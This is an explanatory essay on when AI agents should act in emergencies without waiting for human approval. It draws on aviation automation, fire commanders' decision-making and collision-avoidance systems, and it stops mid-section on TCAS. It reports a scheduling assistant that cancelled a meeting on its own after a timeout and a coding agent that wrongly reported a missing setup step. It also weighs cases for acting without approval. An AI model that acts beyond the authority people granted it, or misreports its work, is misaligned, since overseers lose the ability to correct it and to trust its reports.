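# When to let AI act on its own in fast-moving emergencies

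## The cost of waiting and the cost of a wrong action

If one of an airliner's engines fails during the takeoff run, the aircraft can still stop before the runway runs out as long as it is below a speed called V1. Above V1, the crew should take off on the remaining power and come back to land. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, writes that the pilots have one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what it means, decide, and pull back the throttles if they are going to stop. If a computer detected the failure and asked the captain's permission to brake, reading the message could use up the time in which braking was still safe.

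This section covers when people should let an AI agent act alone because stopping to check would do more harm than a mistake. An AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world or in a computer system rather than only giving advice. An incident is an unplanned event that is causing or threatening harm and needs action before anyone fully understands it, such as a fire or the failure of a bank's payment system. Engineers have argued over how to divide work between people and machines since at least the 1950s, and research on shifting control between the two during operation began in aviation. Harel's *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design* proposes letting automation overrule a person only when immediate action is essential to prevent an accident. This rule is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out what happens if the machine is wrong.

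### Approval, veto and takeover

Override means any way a person prevents, stops, changes or reverses a machine's action. Override arrangements differ mainly in what happens if the person does nothing.

Under **approval before action**, the AI proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. For example, an agent that finds a faulty server cannot restart it until an engineer clicks a button. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this approval before any irreversible step, such as sending emails, deleting files or making purchases.

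With a **veto window**, the machine announces an action and takes it unless a person objects in time. The same agent would post a notice that it will restart the server in sixty seconds, then restart it if nobody objected. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in 1978 on which approval is level 5 and the veto window is level 6. The one-level difference matters because at level 6 the machine can act without a person's approval. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. Of the levels compared, the veto window gave the shortest expected completion time. Operators had the lightest mental workload at level 7, where the machine acts first and tells them afterwards.

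In a **takeover**, the machine is already acting and a person seizes control, as when a pilot disconnects the autopilot. This can go badly. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes a Boeing 747 that lost its rightmost engine at 41,000 feet near San Francisco in 1985. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, but the pilots were watching their falling airspeed and did not realise how much correction it was applying. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived about 32,000 feet before he regained control. In software, the right moment for a takeover can be hard to recognise. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a file from the wrong location and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. After the first mistake, a supervisor could reasonably have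 taken over, checked the agent more closely or left it alone.

### An inequality for a single action

The basic trade-off needs five quantities. Let *c* be the harm per minute of delay, *t* the minutes that approval takes, and *L* the loss from a wrong action. Let *p* be the agent's error rate alone and *q* the error rate with human approval. Acting at once has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Waiting costs *c* × *t* for certain, plus *q* × *L* for the mistakes that get past the person. Acting without approval is therefore better when

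*c* × *t* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*

The left side is the price of waiting and the right side is the value of the person's check.

Suppose a failed payment system costs a company $5,000 a minute, and an engineer needs 12 minutes to wake up, log in and approve a repair. Waiting for approval then costs $60,000. The wrong repair is made 10% of the time if the agent acts alone and 4% of the time if the engineer has to approve it. If a wrong repair would destroy records and cost $2 million, approval saves 0.06 × $2 million, or $120,000, on average, so the agent should wait. If the engineer could undo a wrong repair, so that it cost only $200,000, approval would save $12,000 on average, and the agent should act without it.

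The agent and the engineer are equally reliable in both cases. The only difference is whether someone can undo the mistake, which is why much practical advice sorts actions by reversibility. But that advice often leaves out the cost of waiting. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sends a decision to a person if the agent's confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the action costs too much, but it doesn't account for delay. An agent following that rule would hold back an irreversible action for 12 minutes even if each minute cost $50,000, so waiting would cost $600,000 to save $120,000.

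*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) uses a closely related inequality to choose between an AI agent and a chat assistant. In that paper, the agent is worth using when its advantage in reliability exceeds the extra time and friction it adds, divided by the loss from a failure.

### Where the inequality misleads

The error rates are the weakest part of this comparison because estimating them requires similar past cases. Developers can measure in tests how often AI agents make mistakes when repairing software outages, but there are no past cases to measure for a new kind of incident, which is often the kind people worry about most.

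If delay costs $60,000 and $2 million is at stake, waiting for approval is worthwhile only if the engineer cuts the error rate by more than three percentage points. The assumed cut was six, so a modest error in that estimate would reverse the decision. With $200,000 at stake, the engineer would have to cut the error rate by more than 30 points, which is impossible if the agent is wrong only 10% of the time. The decision to act in that case doesn't depend on *q*, though it still depends on *p*.

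*L* poses a different problem because it is an average, which rare disasters can dominate. Suppose that one wrong repair in a thousand, in the supposedly reversible case, set off a $5 billion loss. The average loss would jump from $200,000 to about $5.2 million, approval would save $312,000, and the agent should wait after all. A few dozen trials are too few to estimate a one-in-a-thousand outcome well. If the worst outcome has no sensible upper bound, the calculation stops being useful and people need some other rule, such as a flat prohibition. Delay poses the same problem, since a fire can get out of control while someone looks for the right person to ask.

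If the reviewer approves everything, *q* equals *p*, the right side of the inequality is zero, and each minute of waiting is wasted. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for users who face so many prompts that they click approve by reflex. A designer who measured *q* with fresh, attentive reviewers would overestimate how much loss the approval step prevents. With the actual *q*, the inequality would favour letting the agent act alone, but only because reviewers had stopped checking. If *L* is large, it is probably better to repair the check, for instance by approving low-risk actions automatically so that people see fewer prompts.

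Silence can have the same effect. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, gave members of a research group software assistants that rescheduled meetings and volunteered people for presentations. When an early version had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. This is the worst combination in the inequality, because the group bore the whole delay and still got the agent's unaided error rate. Scerri and colleagues fixed this by letting the assistant plan ahead and gain time with little disruption, for example by postponing a meeting for 15 minutes to give the user another chance to answer.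 In some incidents, a small reversible action can similarly slow the damage and so lower *c* while a person decides.

The time *t* also varies if one person supervises several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, prove that no rule based on each task separately can be optimal, because every question delays the answers to the others. They also count the work an agent can do while its question is pending, so asking early wastes less time than it first appears. In simulated sets of three or four tasks, their policy cut total cost by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. They assume that the person's answers are always right, which makes *q* zero, but a person answering questions in an emergency at three in the morning may get some wrong.

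An agent also usually takes more than one action during an incident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models what happens when errors spread through later steps that nobody reviewed. If errors do not spread, people should review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In one example, where the expected harm per action is a third of the cost of review, the policy with the lowest total cost leaves 78% of actions unreviewed.

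People can also give approval before an emergency. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions delegate authority by ratifying rules rather than every decision, and proposes the same for AI agents. An agent would act freely inside an agreed boundary, ask at its edge, and escalate or abstain beyond it. It would need more confidence for more severe actions. This brings *t* close to zero during the crisis, but it works only if whoever wrote the rules foresaw something similar.

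### Horvitz's threshold: act, ask or do nothing

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out a more general version in 1999, for a problem with much lower stakes. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted that, or do nothing.

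If the software can only act or do nothing, without asking the user first, it should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above *h* / (*b* + *h*). Here *b* is the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, compared with doing nothing, and *h* is the harm of acting when the user does not. At that threshold, acting and doing nothing have the same expected value. If a needless action does one unit of harm and a wanted one brings four units of benefit, the threshold is 20%. The threshold changes with context. For example, a user in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help, so *b* rises and the threshold falls.

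Adding the option to ask replaces the single threshold with two. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but asking about a wanted action is less useful than taking it. The software should therefore do nothing when the action is unlikely to be wanted, act when it is very likely to be wanted, and ask in the middle range. Horvitz did not apply this to emergencies, but a harmful delay would narrow the middle range. The values below are invented, on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1. Acting scores 1 if the action is needed and 0 if it is not. Doing nothing scores 0.2 if the action is needed and 1 if it is not. Asking scores 0.8 if the action is not needed.

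| Score for asking when the action is needed | Probabilities at which asking is best |
|---|---|
| 0.9 (the answer comes quickly) | 22% to 89% |
| 0.4 (the answer comes late) | 50% to 57% |
| 0.3 (the answer comes later still) | none |

In the last row, the software should act if the probability is above 56% and otherwise do nothing. It should never ask the person, even though the person's answer may be as good as in the earlier rows.

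LookOut had two advantages that an agent responding to an incident lacks. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, so its probabilities were based on data. A wrong guess also only opened a calendar window the user didn't want.

At the start of the 1990s, Horvitz and Rutledge, in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, built Protos, a program that weighed the benefit of further reasoning against the harm of delay in emergency medicine. They measured that harm in micromorts per second, a micromort being a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. In one example, a patient had either a life-threatening breathing disorder that called for dangerous ventilation or only a minor reaction. Protos stopped calculating after 20 seconds and recommended against the treatment. When the researchers lowered the harm assigned to each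 second of delay, it reasoned for 40 seconds and reached the same recommendation. The certainty needed to justify the risk of treatment also rose over time, because late treatment does less good.

The closest precursor to the inequality above is the expected cost of delay and misdiagnosis, a measure from Horvitz and Seiver's *Time-Critical Action*. It is the value of the best action now minus the value of what people are likely to do later, including their mistakes. Horvitz and Seiver also distinguish harm that grows with every minute from harm that arrives all at once at a deadline. A constant *c* describes the first kind fairly well, but it describes a take-off badly because the harm there is of the second kind.

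### Who should abort a take-off

V1 is a deadline in this sense. According to Code7700, an aviation reference site, it is the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop. US rules add a margin to the stopping distance equal to two seconds of travel at V1. A pilot who rightly decides to stop but does so a moment too late may run off the end of the runway. Consulting a colleague uses up the same seconds. According to Code7700 (2019), many major airlines let only the captain abort, and the first officer may only announce what is wrong.

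Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. In the model, a sensor can give a false alert, and the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, unable to tell whether the alert is true. Misreading is possible because a burst tyre or a bird strike may produce symptoms similar to those of engine failure. Wrong and late decisions cause losses that vary with the situation. Inagaki compared the expected losses after an alert and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, who should have authority depends on the circumstances.

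Better displays can help pilots, but experiments suggest that they don't make the transfer of authority unnecessary. The usual warning reads "Engine failure", which means stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies when there is little time to do so. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) tested a display that said "Go" or "Abort" instead. It worked better, but decisions were still less accurate than when authority passed between pilot and computer according to the situation.

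The proof holds under the model's assumptions and depends heavily on the one about hesitation. If a pilot recognised the failure immediately and correctly, the computer would add little, even near V1. How far we can rely on such recognition depends on how expert intuition forms, and some of the best evidence on that comes from studies of fire commanders and intensive-care nurses.

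## Fire commanders and intensive-care nurses: when intuition can be trusted

In 1985 the US Army funded a small Ohio research company, Klein Associates, to study how experts decide when they have almost no time. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues chose to study fire commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at the scene of a fire. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco reported in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988) that the commanders rarely compared possible actions. The researchers had guessed that a commander under pressure would narrow the options to two and compare those.

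The project was one of the first in naturalistic decision making (NDM), the study of how experienced people decide in real settings with time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. Most earlier researchers had given novices artificial tasks in a laboratory and measured how far their answers fell short of the mathematically best one. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, writes that NDM concentrates on tasks with no right answer and so takes experts' strategies as its standard. This makes NDM studies good at describing how experts decide but poor at detecting their mistakes.

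### What the commanders reported

The researchers interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years of firefighting experience and a minimum of 12. Each officer recounted a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over it to establish what the officer had seen, known and considered at each point. The interviews produced 32 accounts, 29 of them about fires, two about rescues and one about a gas leak. The researchers identified 156 decision points in these accounts, moments when the officer could have done something else.

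| How the officer decided | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Recognition accounts for 127 of the 156 decisions, or 81%. Some later summaries give 117 of 134, or 87%, because they leave out a week-long fire at an oil-pumping station that was far outside the local crews' experience. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from ShadowBox Training, a company linked to Klein, attributes most of the other 29 decisions to that fire, but by the original counts, only 12 came from it. The original report is slightly inconsistent too, as its discussion mentions 16 comparisons rather than 18.

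The officers estimated that they made 132 of the decisions in under a minute. Those estimates leave out the time they spent working out what was happening, which Klein and his colleagues came to regard as the more important part in many cases. When officers did compare options, they usually chose based on a single consideration, such as speed or safety. According to ShadowBox Training, one chief began his interview by saying that he didn't make decisions and only followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that nobody had written it down.

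### A fire in a laundry chute

Klein and his colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model. A commander recognises a situation as familiar, imagines how the first workable action would play out, and takes that action if it seems likely to work. One of their cases, a call to an apartment building, illustrates most of these steps.

On the way, the commander expected a rubbish fire in the basement. He saw no smoke at the front of the building, but when he went down at the rear, he found flames in the laundry chute that had already risen past the basement ceiling. He recognised this kind of fire. In the RPD model, someone who recognises a situation also knows which cues matter, what to expect next, what goal is sensible and what action is usual. Here the cue was flame in a vertical shaft, which he could expect to climb. The goal was to put it out, and the usual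 action was to spray it from above, so he sent a hose to the second floor and did not consider evacuating the building.

Then the fire spread further than he expected. It had passed the third floor, and from outside he saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front. In the model, a commander reassesses the situation when an expectation fails. He pictured the fire running up the chute to the fourth floor, hitting the ceiling there and spreading along the hall towards the front. If that was right, he could no longer contain it without great risk to the residents. His goal changed from putting out the fire to getting people out. He called a second alarm, planning to have the new crews search the fourth floor and keep clear the front stairway, which had hardly mattered until then.

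A commander with a few seconds to spare may also test the action itself by imagining it carried out. In another case, a semi-conscious woman was dangling face down from the supports of a highway sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander thought of the standard rescue harness, pictured his crew turning her over to fit it, and rejected it as too dangerous. A second standard strap had the same problem, and he saw no simple way to adapt it. He then thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can be put on from behind. In less than a minute, he had considered each option on its own and stopped at the first that seemed workable.

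It only partly worked. Ladder belts are sized to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through hers into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler. RPD helps a commander find an acceptable action quickly, but the commander may miss a better one.

### What the nurses noticed

In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. One of their examples is a group of nurses in a neonatal intensive-care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter went back through particular cases with them and identified a range of cues, some of which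 had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and based a training programme on them.

In a related study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20% to 40% of babies who develop it. Almost every early sign, such as a slightly swollen belly, also appears in babies who don't have the disease. An experienced nurse who sees one or two of these signs watches the baby more closely. If two or more appear together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, she usually calls a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that they can stop the baby's feeds and a doctor can investigate. If she sees a late sign,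 such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, she calls at once.

The nurse's suspicion therefore leads to a phone call and a pause in feeding, while the doctor decides on treatment. If the nurse is wrong, the pause probably does little harm and is easy to reverse. Nobody let these nurses treat a baby on intuition alone, even though their intuition may well have beaten a test and people often cite them as proof that it can.

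Militello also found some evidence against the idea that expertise takes decades. The 14 nurses whom managers had nominated as experts averaged ten years in intensive care. The other five had worked there for one to three years but used similar strategies. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn this task, though with only five nurses in the less experienced group, she could have missed a real difference. She asked the nurses for examples of suspicions that proved wrong and cases they had missed, but these examples don't give a rate of false alarms.

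### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an F-14 fighter, killing 290 people. *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that the crew had acted under severe stress and that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight. On that account, the lack of evidence led the captain to fire, much as a system with a veto window acts if no one objects. The Pentagon faulted one officer for not verifying the information he passed to the captain.

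The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. In 1989, about 30 researchers who studied decisions in natural settings met to compare their findings, which led to the NDM movement. The disaster therefore did as much to launch the field as the successes of fire commanders did.

Later research found that officers on cruisers of the same class also used RPD. Klein cites a study of real air-defence incidents in which commanding officers and their tactical officers compared options less than 5% of the time. The officers on the *Vincennes* probably made decisions much as a good fire commander does, but their practice was different. A fire commander can see within a minute or so whether the water is working, while a cruiser captain may go a whole career without firing at a hostile aircraft and has to get most feedback from exercises.

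### Memory, reputation and helmet cameras

The fireground figures rest on what officers remembered. More than a third of the incidents were less than three months old, but four were more than five years old. People also cannot always report how they reached a decision, even a recent one. Klein and colleagues acknowledged these limits and presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for their model. Officers often could not think of any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest one before they could count a decision. The team also did not formally measure whether different coders would classify a decision the same way.

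In the study's favour, its methods would tend to lower the share of decisions attributed to recognition. The interviewers expected officers to compare options and asked about that first. They also chose difficult incidents, in which an officer should have been most likely to deliberate.

More seriously, the researchers did not set out to measure whether the decisions were right, and they noticed errors of judgement in some cases. The 81% therefore describes how the decisions were made and can't be used to estimate the error rates *p* and *q* in the inequality for acting without approval. NDM researchers usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, who might say that a fire would not have spread so far if a certain captain had been there. Such a reputation reflects results to some extent, but it only ranks people against one another, so the best clinician in a hospital may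 still predict less accurately than a simple formula.

Helmet-camera footage shows what commanders did without relying on their memory. In *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue* (2015), Cohen-Hatton and Honey summarise a study they did with Philip Butler, using footage from UK incident commanders at 33 real incidents. The researchers coded everything the commanders did as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. After assessing, a commander was more likely to go straight to action than to state a plan, even at the start of an incident, when planning should be most common.

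This agrees well with what American officers had told interviewers 30 years earlier. But a commander who plans silently looks the same on film as one who doesn't plan, so the footage doesn't settle what commanders are thinking. The summary also omits how good the decisions were.

Evidence from a wide range of other occupations also supports RPD, but with a similar limit. Klein reports that RPD fitted between 50% and 95% of decisions by experienced people such as tank platoon leaders, wildland firefighters and design engineers. But he was summarising evidence for his own model, in a report for the Army, which had paid for the original research.

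### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when intuition can be trusted, but they mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory. Skilled intuition therefore requires reliable cues and a chance to learn them.

The first condition is a high-validity environment, in which observable cues have a stable relationship to what happens next or to what an action will do. A building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs. Public information probably doesn't predict the future price of a share, because if it did, buyers would already have moved the price. Long-term political forecasting also fails this condition. In Philip Tetlock's long study, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A high-validity environment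 can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good players lose plenty of hands but learn to recognise favourable bets.

The person must also have had enough opportunity to learn the cues, which takes prolonged practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structural supports. Despite their experience, the firefighters had never had the chance to learn how such a building behaves.

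The pumping-station fire in Klein's own study was a similar case. A storage tank had ruptured, and the flames stood more than 50 feet high. The crews from six small towns had never seen anything like it, so their experienced officers were, in effect, novices. They spent two days trying to work out what to do and a third day only planning. They contained the fire after a week, largely thanks to consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw immediately what was needed.

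Feedback can also be quick, clear and misleading. Robin Hogarth calls settings where this happens wicked environments. One of his examples is an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself, and each correct prediction made him more confident in his intuition.

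Kahneman and Klein also warn about **fractionated expertise**, which they think is the norm: professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors can be good at judging money owed to a company and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Klein emphasizes that real experts often notice when a case is odd, particularly in jobs where mistakes have direct consequences for them. Kahneman worries more about people who get good feedback on short-term questions and carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones.

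Kahneman and Klein agree that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because correct and mistaken intuitions come to mind in the same way. How confident people feel often depends on whether the evidence is consistent, so a few flimsy reports that repeat one another can make them far too sure. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell who would do well. He still felt certain after results from the training school showed that the predictions were almost worthless. He and Klein conclude that it is safer to ask how regular the environment is and how the person learned it.

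### Where algorithms do better

Kahneman and Klein then ask when an algorithm should replace the expert. They cite a review by William Grove and colleagues of 136 comparisons between human judgement and mechanical prediction, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The algorithm did better in 63, neither side had an advantage in 65, and the clinicians did better in only eight.

They identify two settings in which algorithms clearly outperform people. One is an environment of very low validity, where the cues are so weak that people struggle to find them or use them consistently. Lewis Goldberg showed how much consistency matters by asking 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests and then building a statistical model of each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models had no extra information,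 but they weighed the test results the same way every time. The other setting is an environment of very high validity, such as an automatic airport train, where people know what to do and fail only when their attention lapses.

The 2009 analysis places fires and sick babies in the middle range, with fairly high validity, and leaves the most room for human skill there. But it deals mainly with formulas that combine a short list of variables, whereas modern AI systems can find useful cues in raw data. Chess already fit the analysis poorly in 2009. Computers had overtaken the best players even though the game is full of learnable patterns, and lapses of attention only partly explained why. We shouldn't assume that people keep an advantage in the middle range.

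Five requirements for using an algorithm have aged better. Kahneman and Klein ask for:

- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- a reliable and measurable criterion of success
- a body of similar cases
- benefits that justify the cost of building it
- a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete

Approving personal loans meets these requirements fairly well, and Kahneman and Klein report that algorithms have made loan decisions faster, cheaper and fairer. An unusual emergency can easily fail the third and fifth requirements, because there are few similar cases and the incident may itself be a change in conditions. Machine learning relaxes the first requirement because the developer no longer has to list the variables, but the system still needs access to the right information.

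Kahneman and Klein also insist that when an algorithm replaces human judgement, people must continuously monitor its performance and any relevant changes in its environment. This is compatible with letting a machine act alone during an emergency, as long as somebody studies its record and can withdraw its authority. They concede that this supervision is hard to maintain because people become passive once an algorithm is in charge, a problem related to automation bias.

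### Practising for rare fires

Fire commanders have never learned from real fires alone. Kahneman and Klein suppose that an experienced commander has imagined many more fires than he has fought, over years of thinking and talking about them. UK commanders now attend fewer incidents than their predecessors did, so deliberate simulation is becoming more important. The NFCC, which represents UK fire chiefs, advises fire services to give commanders plenty of chances to practise making decisions.

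Cohen-Hatton and Honey tested whether a short course could make commanders plan more explicitly. Half the commanders had about an hour of standard training. The others spent the same time learning to ask themselves three questions before acting: what their goal was, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits were worth the risks.

The researchers ran the first experiment in virtual reality, where commanders dealt with a house fire, a road collision and a burning skip. The second experiment recreated these incidents on a training ground with real crews and a fire engine. For the third, the researchers set fire to a disused accommodation building and called commanders out as if to a real emergency. Each scenario included surprises, such as new information about where a missing child was.

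| Setting | Commanders | Times a commander anticipated what might happen (standard / new training) | Seconds to respond to a surprise (standard / new training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 46 | 5.0 / 11.8 | 5.7 / 4.5 |
| Training ground | 10 | 3.2 / 4.8 | 2.6 / 1.8 |
| Live burn | 24 | 0.9 / 4.9 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

Commanders with standard training usually went straight from assessment to action in all three settings, as their colleagues had done at real incidents. The three questions removed that tendency, and in virtual reality they reversed it. The increase in anticipation was statistically significant in virtual reality and in the live burn, but none of the differences in response time were significant.

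An article from CREST, a UK centre for research on security threats, says that the training increased planning without delaying action and that the UK fire service now uses the questions in its operations. The claim about delay is a little too strong, because commanders with the new training took about a second longer to respond in the most realistic setting, and an experiment with only 24 people could easily have missed a real difference of that size. A second probably matters little at a house fire but would matter a great deal to a pilot approaching V1. Cohen-Hatton and Honey also acknowledge that they had no direct evidence of better communication and did not know whether decisions improved.

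Commanders behaved similarly in the simulations and at real incidents, which is encouraging for the use of simulated experience in place of field experience, but there was one difference. At real incidents, commanders who had formed a plan were as likely to reassess it as to carry it out. In the simulations, they usually carried it out, even in a building that was on fire. One possible reason is that a scripted incident gives people less cause to doubt their plan. If so, exercises could teach commanders to form good plans but give them too little practice at abandoning them.

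### What counts as experience for an AI agent

Kahneman and Klein were writing mainly about people, but both of their conditions can also be used to judge an AI agent. An agent that repairs a bank's payment system, for example, may have learned from thousands of written accounts of earlier outages. These are useful, but like the interviews with fire officers, they record what seemed important to someone else after acting. The agent gets practice in Kahneman and Klein's sense only when it acts and sees the result. In a simulated payment system it could do so thousands of times a day, far more often than any commander attends a fire, but it would meet only the faults and cues that engineers had thought to include. One fire commander in Klein's study judged the danger partly from the spongy feel of a roof, which officers learn to recognize only by walking on both sound and failing roofs.

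The agent would often get feedback quickly, since errors may stop within seconds of a restart, but that feedback may be ambiguous. The system might have recovered anyway, or the fault might return a week later. A repair that damaged customer records would look like a success until somebody checked them. Feedback could also be wicked in Hogarth's sense. If the agent suspects that a server is about to fail and runs heavy diagnostic tests on it, the extra load could slow the server and seem to confirm the suspicion. Simulation helps because engineers can replay the same fault with and without the agent's action, which is impossible with a real fire.

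Fractionated expertise is a reason to grant an agent permission one task at a time. A long record of restarting servers correctly is little evidence that it can safely restore a database. Its confidence also needs checking task by task. Developers can run many test incidents and see whether the agent is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. This is easier with a machine than with a fire chief, but the results apply only to incidents like those tested.

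The hardest requirement is noticing an unfamiliar case. In Klein's study, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought he ordered the retreat because the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect no longer fit the pattern he knew.

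The officer didn't need a correct diagnosis, because leaving was a sensible response to almost any explanation. An AI agent could use the same approach if its designers gave it expectations to check and a safe action to fall back on. At a factory fire in the same study, the commander knew that smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the source. When it didn't, he began to doubt that he had found the source. Before each repair, an agent could record what should happen and by when, then stop and call an engineer if it doesn't. This would catch some unfamiliar cases even if the agent didn't recognize them as unfamiliar. It would not help if the first sign of trouble came after the damage.

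Computer scientists have also tried to build RPD directly into software. One such agent responds to alarms on a simulated offshore platform, where a fire alarm means going to the mess hall and an evacuation alarm means going to the lifeboats. Its experience takes the form of if–then rules, and training gives each rule a weight. The probability of a possible situation *x* is

*P*(*x*) = exp(Σ *w*ᵢ*n*ᵢ(*x*)) / *Z*

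Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of rule *i*, *n*ᵢ(*x*) is the number of times the situation satisfies that rule, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. If a rule has a weight of 2, a situation that breaks it once is about 7.4 times less likely than an otherwise identical one that satisfies it. The agent can learn bad habits as well as good ones. If it repeatedly connects the fire alarm with the lifeboats during training, it will probably go to the lifeboats in a fire.

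When the rules give two situations nearly the same probability, the agent searches a separate store of general knowledge for a situation that matches its cues, such as smoke and the mess hall. A third component models causes and effects, in place of the commander's imagination. This design deals with doubt between situations the agent already knows. If a new kind of emergency shared most of its cues with a familiar one, the rules would not give two situations similar probabilities, and the agent would confidently act on the wrong match.

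## Aircraft collision avoidance: instructing the pilot and taking the controls

Airliners and fighter jets carry computers that work out how to avoid a crash in the last seconds before impact, but they differ in whether the computer can take the controls. In an airliner, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. In an F-16 fighter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls and pulls the aircraft away from the ground.

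Both hazards meet Kahneman and Klein's first condition for skilled intuition, because height, speed and distance reliably predict a crash. Airline pilots fall short on the second, which is practice. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) counted 1,256 first instructions from TCAS in more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe, or about one per 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one roughly every ten years, so almost all practice has to come from simulators.

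### How TCAS chooses a direction

Two collisions involving airliners, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, killed 226 people. These collisions convinced the US Congress that large aircraft needed a safety net that didn't depend on air traffic controllers (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012).

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, up to once a second. Each reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and TCAS calculates the distance from how long the reply takes to arrive. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to closest approach, called tau in slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Two jets ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have a tau of 40 seconds. If one aircraft is slowly overtaking another, tau can stay large even when they are dangerously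 close, so TCAS also adjusts for distance.

When tau and the predicted miss distance are fairly small, the pilots hear "Traffic, traffic", which warns them to look for the other aircraft. If the threat grows, they hear a resolution advisory such as "Climb, climb". These advisories are only vertical, partly because TCAS measures the other aircraft's bearing poorly and partly because airliners can change height more readily than direction.

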